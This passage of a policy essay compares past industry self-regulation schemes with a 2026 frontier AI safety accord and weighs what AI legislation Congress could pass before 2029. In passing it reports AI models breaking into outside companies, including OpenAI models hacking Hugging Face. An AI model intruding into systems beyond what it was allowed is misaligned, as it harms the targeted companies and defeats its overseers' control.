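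Kennedy put off action in September 1977. The NIH had added experts and public members to its advisory committee, so he could plausibly say that someone was dealing with the problem. Congress could still have acted. Early that year, researchers in San Francisco had cloned the insulin gene using bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and a Senate subcommittee questioned them about it in November. They had destroyed the clones and started again, and nobody had been harmed.

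#### What held the guidelines in place

In June 1978 Kennedy and five other senators asked the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to use his existing powers to fill the gaps. The revised guidelines that December required members of the public to make up a fifth of each laboratory's local safety committee. Califano also told the Food and Drug Administration to make companies follow the guidelines to get approval for products made with the technique. Companies questioned whether this was legal, and the NIH settled for a voluntary procedure. Most companies complied, and from late 1979 some had to accept visits from NIH observers to get approval for large-scale work.

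University scientists had a more pressing reason to comply because they could lose their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried the technique without permission on two patients with an inherited blood disorder. The NIH penalised him on his existing grants and made it harder for him to get new ones for three years. LeRoy Walters, who sat on the NIH committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, lists the fear of losing grants first among the reasons the system worked.

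The recombinant DNA rules were never pure self-regulation. Although scientists wrote most of them, a government agency could take away the scientists' funding. The 1976 guidelines initially had no procedure for changing them, and Fredrickson says in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were practically frozen for two and a half years while the science moved on. Once the NIH had a procedure, it relaxed the rules repeatedly as the evidence improved. Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

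The outcome was good partly because the danger turned out to be small. By contrast, the evidence about frontier AI, including the incidents of 2026, has mostly pointed toward greater danger.

### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Within weeks, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants decided they needed a way to "help each other focus on safety", as board members of the organisation they formed later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By the end of the year they had founded that organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

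The companies feared each other's mistakes. The owner of a well-run plant in Virginia could lose its investment if a badly run plant in Ohio had a serious accident that turned the public against every reactor. Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this situation and regards INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. He interviewed more than 100 people and found that safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident had been appalling.

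The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to each nuclear plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies. INPO then grades the plant and gives the report to its management, but not to the public. It also shows the grades to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a bad plant has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers.

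Insurance adds some financial pressure. The power companies own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. An operator that left INPO would have trouble insuring a reactor worth billions of dollars.

#### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of these pressures, and two warnings in 1986 did not fix its problems. In January, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that standards there were "unacceptably low" (*Peach Bottom Chronology*, by Three Mile Island Alert, a nuclear safety campaign group). In June, the NRC fined the company $200,000 and complained of a "generally complacent attitude" among the operators.

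The NRC then learned that operators were sleeping on duty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes this as a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated. On 31 March 1987 the commission ordered the company to shut down both reactors.

Pate wrote again in January 1988, calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC with a note saying he believed it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC later fined the company and some of its employees. The company's fine was the largest the NRC had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988).

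INPO had identified the problem more than a year before the shutdown, which supports inspection by experts from the same industry. But it could not make a stubborn company act until the NRC had closed the plant. The case also shows a drawback of secrecy, because people living near Peach Bottom could have put pressure on the company in 1986 if they had known about Pate's first letter.

#### How well the system has worked

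The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. A typical reactor used to have several emergency shutdowns a year. By 2011 it had about one every three years, according to a report by the consultants StoneTurn (2011). The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

Backing from a regulator doesn't guarantee that self-regulation will work either. In autumn 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down. Senior officials didn't issue the order, partly to protect the plant's finances, and workers later found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel (SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*). Just before that, the NRC had rated Davis-Besse among the top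 performers.

INPO now has semi-official standing. It helped prepare the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's latest account to other governments of its nuclear safety.

### Video games

On 9 December 1993 Senators Joe Lieberman and Herb Kohl opened hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which players could tear out an opponent's heart. *'Finish Him!'*, in Mental Floss, reports that Lieberman would have preferred a ban but recognised that it would raise free speech problems. He asked the industry to rate its games and threatened government oversight if it refused.

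In February 1994 he introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission. The industry could stop it by setting up a single ratings body of its own (Gaming History 101 (2011)). This closely resembles the bargain in Segerson and Miceli's model, because the threat was credible and the companies had good reason to believe that cooperation would remove it.

The main obstacle to a shared rating system was the rivalry between Sega and Nintendo. Sega already rated its own games, and Nintendo would not adopt a competitor's system. *Content Rated By* (Harris, 2019), an oral history commissioned by the ratings board, begins with Nintendo's American chairman mocking the head of Sega with a poem in a press release. But both companies joined ten other large game makers in a new trade association, which designed a neutral system. The senators praised it, and Lieberman called the day "a turning point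 in the battle to protect our kids" (Supermarket News, *Rating system gets 2 senators votes*). The Entertainment Software Rating Board opened in September 1994, nine months after the first hearing.

Retailers helped enforce the rating system. Toys R Us had already refused to sell some violent games after the hearings, according to The Savvy Gamer's *When Mortal Kombat Forced the Creation of ESRB Ratings*. Most big retailers eventually refused to sell unrated games, and console makers did not allow them on their machines, so a publisher that ignored the board would lose most of its sales.

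The video game industry eventually got good results by the standard it had set itself. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission sent teenagers into shops to buy games rated for people over 17, and 85% succeeded. By 2013 only 13% did. It is unclear whether this protected anyone, because researchers still disagree about how much harm violent games do.

Federal video game ratings might not have survived in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, on free speech grounds. The game companies had probably given in to a threat that was legally weaker than it looked. They had little reason to resist, because putting a label on a box costs almost nothing. OpenAI's new monitoring, by contrast, is a large expense.

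### The power grid

A fault in one part of an electricity grid can spread across several states in minutes. After one such failure blacked out much of the Northeast in 1965, power companies formed what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write voluntary rules. Mondaq (2005) dates its founding to 1968.

By the late 1990s, many people in the electricity industry thought voluntary rules were no longer enough. The industry had become competitive, and a company that spent money on reliability could lose customers to one that did not. Draft bills for a compulsory system of supervised self-regulation existed as early as 1998 (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*), but Congress did not pass them.

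On 14 August 2003 the grid failed again, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong (ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*). Investigators found both violations and faults in the rules. FirstEnergy, an Ohio company, had let trees grow into its power lines and had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC had no power to fine it.

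Companies and policymakers now argued for mandatory rules, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Explainer*. But Congress took two years to act because it had put the reliability rules inside a much larger energy bill, which stalled over unrelated disputes such as who should pay for pollution from a petrol additive. An AI bill attached to a larger one could be delayed in the same way.

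The Energy Policy Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 8 August 2005, called for a self-regulatory organization for the grid under FERC's supervision. In July 2006 FERC chose NERC, which Troutman's *The Brief History of Mandatory Reliability Standards* calls "the only obvious candidate". The first mandatory rules took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout and nine years after the first draft bills.

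The industry kept its organisation and much of its influence over the rules, but companies could no longer ignore them. Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* explains that the law made violations subject to penalties. The companies gave up less than the accountants did in 2002, partly because they had supported the change and partly because they had a working body that Congress could build on.

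A supervised SRO can still leave important precautions voluntary until after a deadly failure. When a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, NERC, which FERC supervises, advised power plants to protect their equipment against freezing but did not require it. Many plants did not do enough. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut power to millions of Texans, and state officials counted 246 deaths. NERC and FERC then made winter preparation mandatory.

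### Securities dealers

Stockbrokers outside the exchanges accepted supervision without a disaster of their own, although the crash of 1929 had already given Congress good reason to regulate finance. In January 1938 Senator Francis Maloney introduced a bill, written largely by the SEC, to let dealers form associations that would police their members. A committee of mostly large firms then revised it to keep as much independence as possible, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Maloney Act on 25 June 1938, the same day he signed the new drug law.

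Dealers did not have to join the association, FINRA's predecessor, but the law made it expensive to stay out, because members could trade with each other at wholesale prices while non-members had to pay retail. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* describes this as a government-approved cartel. The arrangement brought in most of the industry and made expulsion a powerful punishment, since an expelled dealer lost the discount. William Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, compared the commission's role to a shotgun kept behind the door, loaded and well oiled, in the hope of never using it.

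Congress could attract AI developers that do not want to join a self-regulatory body by offering members a valuable benefit, such as the protection from lawsuits that Dean Ball proposes, instead of requiring them to join. But a benefit large enough to attract every developer may also keep new ones out.

### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a code of good practice that its main trade association required every member to adopt. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the code to 1989 and says its purpose was to improve the industry's poor public image. At first nobody outside the companies checked whether they followed the code, and the association did not punish those that ignored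 it.

Congress passed a law in 1986 that made factories report the toxic chemicals they released, which gave researchers data to test Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that the members were improving more slowly.

Members' slower improvement is better explained by some of them using the programme as cover than by dirtier companies being keener to join. Dirtier companies may have been keener, because a good reputation by association was worth more to them, but a company with a bad record has more easy improvements to make, so it should usually improve faster. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

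The industry's spokesman replied in 2002 that the programme had changed, citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) also reports Lenox's view that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. King later said that the research had helped bring about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he argues that effective programmes have a way to coerce their members, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

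Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, has lasted more than 35 years, even though its members did worse than other companies for much of the first ten. It never had to replace the law, because environmental agencies were regulating chemical plants the whole time.

### Nine industries compared

The table also includes the AI accord and the three industries whose self-regulation ended in mandatory law. The last column gives the harm that prompted or tested each scheme.

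| Industry | Firms or members | Outside checking | Sanction | Public backstop | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ended in mandatory law** | | | | | |
| Cars, to 1966 | Four large makers | None | None | Safety rules for government cars only | About 49,000 road deaths in 1965 |
| Medicines, to 1938 | Hundreds | Doctors' association, if the maker asked | Loss of its approval | Weak 1906 law | 105 deaths from one product |
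| Accounting, to 2002 | Five dominant firms by the end | Other accounting firms | Rarely used | SEC, at a distance | Huge losses for investors |
| **Put under supervision** | | | | | |
| Power grid, from 2005 | Hundreds | NERC, under FERC | Fines | FERC | Blackout for 50 million people |
| Securities dealers, from 1938 | Thousands | The dealers' association | Loss of wholesale prices; expulsion | SEC | Losses for investors |
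| **Survived** | | | | | |
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly university laboratories | NIH and local committees | Loss of grants | NIH; health secretary | None known from the laboratory work |
| Nuclear power | About 55 companies | INPO teams | Bad grades; dearer insurance | NRC can close a plant | Partial meltdown in 1979 |
| Video games | 12 founders | Ratings board; federal test purchases | Shops refuse unrated games | Threat of a federal commission | Disputed |
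| Chemicals | Under 200 | None at first | None at first | Environmental law | Thousands of deaths at Bhopal |
| **Undecided** | | | | | |
| AI accord, 2026 | Six signers | An auditor each company chooses | None | Export controls; bills in Congress | Break-ins at outside companies |

Nine cases are too few to prove anything, especially since people remember these industries because something dramatic happened to them. But some explanations fit the table much better than others.

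The number of firms in an industry explains very little about whether it kept control of its rules. Four carmakers and five accounting firms lost control of theirs, while thousands of securities dealers kept much of theirs. A small group can agree more easily, but it can also agree to do nothing, as the carmakers did for years.

The presence of sanctions fits the outcomes better. Leaving aside chemicals, in four of the five schemes that succeeded or were put under supervision, a company that ignored the rules could lose something valuable before any court got involved, such as a grant, shelf space, cheaper insurance or wholesale prices. The electric grid had no such sanctions until 2005, and a blackout ended its reliance on voluntary rules. In the three industries that got mandatory laws, companies faced little penalty for misbehaving until the scandal.

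The chemical industry is the exception, and its case suggests that survival also depends on luck and low expectations. Its Responsible Care programme had no real sanctions, but the United States did not have a disaster comparable to Bhopal. After one, Congress would probably have questioned what the programme had achieved. The electricity grid's voluntary rules also looked fairly successful for more than 30 years before they failed in a single afternoon.

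Self-regulation seems to need more to produce good results than to survive. Nuclear power has the best record of the dangerous industries in the table. It combined expert inspectors with a regulator that could close a plant, and Peach Bottom shows that the inspectors needed the regulator. Accounting had inspections but little risk of punishment. None of the nine is a clear example of a dangerous industry that became safe through self-regulation alone. Video games come closest to pure self-regulation, and they are also the least dangerous product on the list.

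#### Where AI is similar

A serious accident at any AI developer could damage all of them, as it could in the nuclear industry, so careful companies have a real interest in their competitors' safety. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI resemble INPO's teams, but they come from independent organisations. They also publish some of what they find, which already puts AI ahead of nuclear power, where the reports stay private.

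The politics of AI regulation resemble those around the DNA research bills of 1977. Congress has several serious bills, the companies and universities that would have to obey them are lobbying hard, and the two sides disagree about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. The DNA bills failed, but their supporters lost interest largely because the science became more reassuring, and AI developers cannot count on the same happening with AI.

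#### Where AI is different

The biggest difference between the AI and nuclear power industries is competition. In the 1980s most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so a plant manager in Georgia lost nothing by showing a colleague from Illinois how to run a reactor more safely. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions of dollars. AI companies will therefore need independent inspectors, whereas the nuclear industry could use its own people.

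AI also changes faster than nuclear reactors, which stay much the same for decades, so INPO could spend years working out what a good control room looked like. The DNA guidelines are a better warning for AI because they fell behind the science within six months. An AI scheme would have to revise its tests several times a year from the start.

The federal government has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI. The NRC could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant under a licence that set out what the operators had to do, and it had inspectors who understood the plant. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, it used a law meant for exports.

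AI companies could copy other industries' sanctions more easily than they could copy those industries' regulators. The government could withhold federal contracts from companies that break the rules, as the NIH could withhold grants from biologists. Insurers could charge more to cover models that have not been independently tested. Cloud computing companies could refuse to run such models, as shops refused to sell unrated games. That sanction would be powerful and would not need a new law, but the largest cloud companies also build their own models. They would be deciding whether to shut out their competitors, who could fairly object if nobody independent was checking the cloud companies' models.

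## What can become law before January 2029

The new Congress will sit from 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029, and Trump's term ends 17 days later. A federal AI law in that period will need either his consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto. State and European laws already bind most of the companies a federal law would cover, and Trump has shown he can take a model off the market without a new law.

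### The votes a bill needs

Most bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but opponents can block the vote by prolonging debate, a tactic called a filibuster. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. If the president then vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, applies these rules to the new Congress. The table widens the House range slightly to allow for the three seats still open in early December.

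| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259–262 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259–262 | 28–31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill, which is optimistic if the bill is strict. Several of the new Democratic senators come from states that usually vote Republican, and some of their colleagues may be running for president.

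Four Republican senators have backed some kind of binding AI rule. Josh Hawley wants compulsory testing, John Kennedy wants an emergency shutdown power, and Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. But they want different laws, so a bill that wins Hawley's support could easily lose Cruz's.

Sarah Binder, who studies filibusters at the Brookings Institution, told Newsweek that a bill written to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more, because few senators sit near the middle. If she is right, a bill that can beat a filibuster is already close to surviving a veto. But voting for a compromise is much easier than voting to defeat your own party's president. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defence bill, and did so on 1 January 2021, after he had lost the election.

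Congress has ways to avoid the filibuster, but the president could still veto whatever it passes. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but the rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, such as most safety duties. Congress can also cancel some agency rules by simple majority, but the accord is not an agency rule. Popli (2026) reports in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* that Chris Van Hollen campaigned to lead the Senate Democrats partly on changing procedures that let bills languish. He lost to Schumer. Binder doubts that Democrats will abolish the filibuster, because Trump could still veto their bills and a future Republican majority would find it easier to pass its own.

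### How long the window stays open

The AI bills of 2026 expire when the new Congress starts, and committees need time to organise, so serious votes are unlikely before about March 2027. Leicht expected the presidential primaries to start making it harder to pass a law in late 2027. That would leave Congress roughly nine good months, out of two years, to pass one.

This estimate may be a little pessimistic, because some bills have to pass. Congress must fund the government by 30 September each year, and it has passed a defence bill every year for more than 60 years. If sponsors attached AI rules to the defence bill, Trump could stop them only by vetoing the whole bill. The defence bill due around December 2027 is probably the best opportunity before he leaves office.

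A bill could also pass in 2028, when members will want to finish what they have started, but the presidential campaign would complicate this. After the election on 7 November, whichever side expects better terms from the next president will prefer to wait. If Congress adjourns within ten days of sending Trump a bill, not counting Sundays, he can kill it by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him. In practice, Congress therefore has until around 20 December 2028 to send him a bill.

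Some Democrats want to move much sooner. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for majority leader for a "day-one plan" on AI in a letter released on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted the plan to cover outside evaluation of models and the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he suggested considering a ban on AI that improves itself without human control. He also proposed a select committee on AI. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both houses and compulsory independent evaluations, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

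A new committee might write a better bill, but it could need months to hire staff and settle which subjects it may take from existing committees. With perhaps nine months available, Democrats would do better to start with bills that already exist.

### The fight over preemption

Trump wants preemption from Congress more than any other AI measure. His allies have been trying to get it since 2025 and have had to offer more with each attempt.

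| Date | Proposal | State laws it would block | What it offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban in a budget bill | Most laws aimed at AI | No federal standard | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | Ban in the annual defence bill | Similar | No meaningful federal standard | House leaders gave up |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | "Onerous" ones, through lawsuits | Nothing binding | States kept passing laws |
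| March 2026 | White House framework | Laws on AI development and "undue burdens" | Protections for children and electricity customers | Recommendations only |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks and audits | Sponsors narrowed it in July |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Laws on certain risks from models | A duty of care, federal testing and a power to block models | Talks stalled |

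The first attempt was the best chance to pass preemption without Democrats, because Republicans had put it in a budget bill they could pass by simple majority. The House passed the bill in May 2025, but governors, child-safety groups and some Republicans objected to its ban on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban on 1 July. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he saw he had lost.

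That November, House Republicans were looking for another bill to attach the ban to, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" the same month. Two weeks later Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the ban. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited the defeat to an unusual coalition that ran from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, and predicted that the industry would have to accept real federal rules in the next round. The later proposals suggest that this prediction was right.

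Trump then tried to act alone with a December order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. One ground for these challenges is that the laws regulate commerce between states, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. But the president cannot override a state law himself, as ArcaMax points out. A lawsuit can remove one law at a time, after months or years, and only if a judge agrees that the law is invalid. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

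The March framework is the clearest statement of what Trump would want in a federal law. The White House (2026) asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. They would also keep control of zoning, so the towns that voted against data centers in November could still block them.

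### Bargains that could pass

The obvious deal is for Democrats to support preemption in exchange for Trump's support for safety rules, because Trump needs Congress to get preemption and Democrats cannot easily pass safety rules without him. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that follows the issue, concluded in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even though Republicans then controlled both houses, which they have since lost.

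The two sides are closer than they sound in their speeches. Both the March framework and the FRONTIER Act would let states keep their general laws and their protections for children. The main conflict is that the White House wants no new federal body to write AI rules, but the bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security to write them. Because this official would be part of the Commerce Department, Trump could describe the arrangement as using an existing agency if he wanted a deal.

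Liability is harder to settle. Van Hollen wants to hold developers responsible for the risks their products create, while the framework would protect them from at least some liability claims. Trahan's planned update to her bill may also make agreement harder. In her article on the election, she says it would put evaluators inside the largest developers, require reports of near misses, and let the government pause a model when its developer has not dealt with a catastrophic risk. Trump might accept the reporting requirement but object to the rest.

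Many safety and consumer groups oppose the trade itself. In September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders to ask for a federal minimum that states could exceed and to warn them not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. ARI (2026) helped organise the letter and signed it. The conservative Institute for Family Studies also supports it, so Republicans will hear the argument from their own side. The Center for American Progress suggests the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a national baseline and leaves states some authority.

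A federal minimum would be good for safety, but it gives companies little reason to support the bill, since they would still face different rules in different states. A better compromise would delay preemption until the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act's first verifier reports might not arrive until 2029, and ending Illinois's audits two years before anything replaces them would make little sense. Congress could also let preemption expire after three years, as the June draft did, so that the industry would have to show that the federal rules were working to get it renewed.

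Other deals would avoid this fight. The March framework asks Congress to keep data centers from raising households' electricity bills, which many Democrats also promised voters. In late September, a fairly weak bill on this was the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats could offer Trump a stronger version and add a duty to report serious AI incidents. A children's safety bill could include the same duty.

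The smallest deal would give the federal testing office CAISI (now officially CAISSI) a permanent legal basis and more money, probably through the defence bill. It has the best chance of passing, but it would disappoint nearly everyone who campaigned for AI rules.

Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards light rules. That is probably right in ordinary times, but it would be much less true after a disaster, when a veto would be far more dangerous for Trump.

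### Rules that already bind the companies

Even if Congress does nothing, American developers will not be free to regulate themselves, because the main frontier safety laws already cover companies that do business in California, New York or Europe, which in practice includes nearly all of them.

| Law | Start | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
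| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Document each model; for the most capable ones, assess and reduce major risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

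California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. But the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A developer that had promised to pause under certain conditions could drop the promise without breaking any law. The fines are also tiny for companies of this size. Even so, Mondaq's *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* reports that SB 53 is widely seen as a de facto national standard, since a developer has little reason to write one framework for California and another for Texas.

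New York's law creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois went further than both on outside checks by requiring an independent audit every year. Trahan says California will soon certify the evaluators who work with frontier developers. Certification would help with one of the accord's biggest weaknesses, the lack of any standard for who counts as an auditor, because the companies could also hire certified evaluators to meet the accord's requirements.

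#### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has the most developed system of co-regulation for frontier AI. The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and AI companies were among the roughly 1,000 participants. The European Commission, which enforces the rules, published the code in July 2025 and approved it a few weeks later.

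Signing the code is voluntary, but the law applies either way. A signatory can show compliance by following the code, while a company that doesn't sign has to show it another way and can expect more questions from the Commission. The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to set risk thresholds before release, send the Commission a report on each model and, in many cases, let outsiders evaluate it.

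OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, as did Amazon and Microsoft, which stayed out of Trump's accord. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, although it later signed the accord. Companies seem willing to sign a detailed code when they would otherwise face the law without one. This supports Segerson and Miceli's idea that voluntary agreements depend on the threat behind them.

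It is too early to say whether the code makes anyone safer. The Commission gained the power to fine developers only four months ago, and OpenAI had signed the code about a year before its models hacked Hugging Face. But the penalties are large enough to matter. A fine of 3% of annual sales would be $12 billion for a company with sales of $400 billion.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Trump rejects a licensing law, but he may already have something close to a licensing system. An executive order from June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licence requirement.

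The Commerce Department's export controls kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market from 12 June to 1 July. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so a company may find it very hard to keep selling a restricted model even at home. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these powers amount to licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive because a developer that shows officials its model and hears an objection now knows what could happen if it releases the model anyway. The developer effectively needs permission, whatever the order calls it.

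It works badly as a licensing system. Developers cannot read the criteria, expect an answer by a deadline or appeal against a refusal, as applicants for a normal licence can. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on challenging agencies in court. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The public cannot tell whether officials are stopping dangerous models, favouring certain companies or doing very little.

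These powers give the accord some force, but they depend on one president's wishes. The next president could revoke the June order on their first day in office, as Trump revoked Biden's.

They also give Congress something to bargain with. Philip Wallach, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, told Newsweek that coalitions large enough to override Trump no longer look inconceivable, particularly on bills that take power back from the presidency. A law that replaced the export-control route with written criteria and a right of appeal would be one such bill. Developers would probably lobby for it, and some Republicans who dislike AI regulation might vote for it to limit presidential power.

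### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | First deadlines under the accord | The companies must have hired auditors |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect | New York starts to enforce frontier safety rules |
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress convenes | Democrats gain subpoenas and committee chairs; old bills expire |
| 12 February 2027 | The White House task force's 120 days end | The administration may propose rules of its own |
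| 30 September 2027 | Government funding runs out | A spending bill could carry AI rules |
| Around December 2027 | Annual defence bill | Probably the best vehicle for a compromise |
| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries begin | Candidates have less reason to settle the issue |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election | One side may decide to wait for the next president |
| About 20 December 2028 | Last practical date to send Trump a bill | After this he can block it without a formal veto |
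| 3 January 2029 | This Congress ends | Unfinished bills expire |

Hearings will probably start well before any votes. Casey Burgat, who directs a legislative affairs programme at George Washington University, expects investigations to be the new majority's most immediate effect because he sees little room for bipartisan lawmaking. WilmerHale expects Democrats to also investigate companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to Trump's White House ballroom. A damaging hearing could change the politics of an AI bill, much as GM's admission changed the politics of car safety in 1966.

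### Three scenarios

The period could end in stalemate, a negotiated statute or a rushed law after a disaster. As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 25% chance of an AI disaster with many identifiable victims before late 2028, and a 60% chance that Congress would respond with a strict law in time. A rushed law is then about 15% likely. Suppose also that, without a disaster, there is a 60% chance that Congress passes a compromise and a 50% chance that Trump lets it become law. A negotiated statute is then a little over 20% likely, and stalemate a little over 60%.

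These inputs are guesses, and reasonable people could set each one 15 points or more higher or lower. The result depends heavily on whether Trump would sign a compromise. If he were certain to sign, the chance of a negotiated statute would double to 45%, and the chance of stalemate would fall to 40%.

#### Stalemate

The best evidence for stalemate comes from September 2026, when conditions for a law were unusually good. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the bill from Cruz, Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar might appear within a week. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the policy window was open and that his company intended to use it. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls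 on action* (2026) that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold he was frustrated that a committee could not take up the bill until after the election. The public was alarmed, a leading developer was supportive and the majority leader was taking part in the talks, but the senators still could not agree within three weeks.

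Trump is the other reason to expect stalemate. On 14 September he said existing powers were adequate, which Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, took as a hint that he would not sign new rules. Democrats may also prefer to campaign on AI rather than compromise. An AI bill would fit well among the popular bills that Wallach expects them to pass, knowing Trump will veto them, to show voters what the party would do after 2028.

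If Washington remained deadlocked, the states would keep adding rules, and more of the auditing would probably follow the laws in Illinois and California than the accord.

#### A negotiated statute

The case for a deal is that each side now needs the other more than it did in 2025. Before the defence-bill defeat, LawAI, a legal research group, thought the preemption talks would most likely end without a deal. Since then, Republicans have lost the ability to pass anything alone, several states have passed frontier AI laws, and models have hacked outside companies. Developers that once hoped for preemption with no federal rules can no longer expect it.

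Cruz will lose his committee chair, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, is next in line. Rozen reported that Cantwell had already contributed to the Senate draft, so she would not have to start from nothing. Thune told reporters in September that Congress could put guardrails on the most serious threats without hurting the United States in the AI race. If he still thinks so as minority leader, finding four Republicans should not be hard.

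Trump would then have to decide whether to sign the bill. He has changed his mind on AI several times in a year, and a bill with preemption would give him something he has repeatedly asked for. He could also let it become law without his signature by taking no action for ten days while Congress is in session. He might prefer that if he did not want to admit that his accord, which he had called a constitution, needed legislation to support it.

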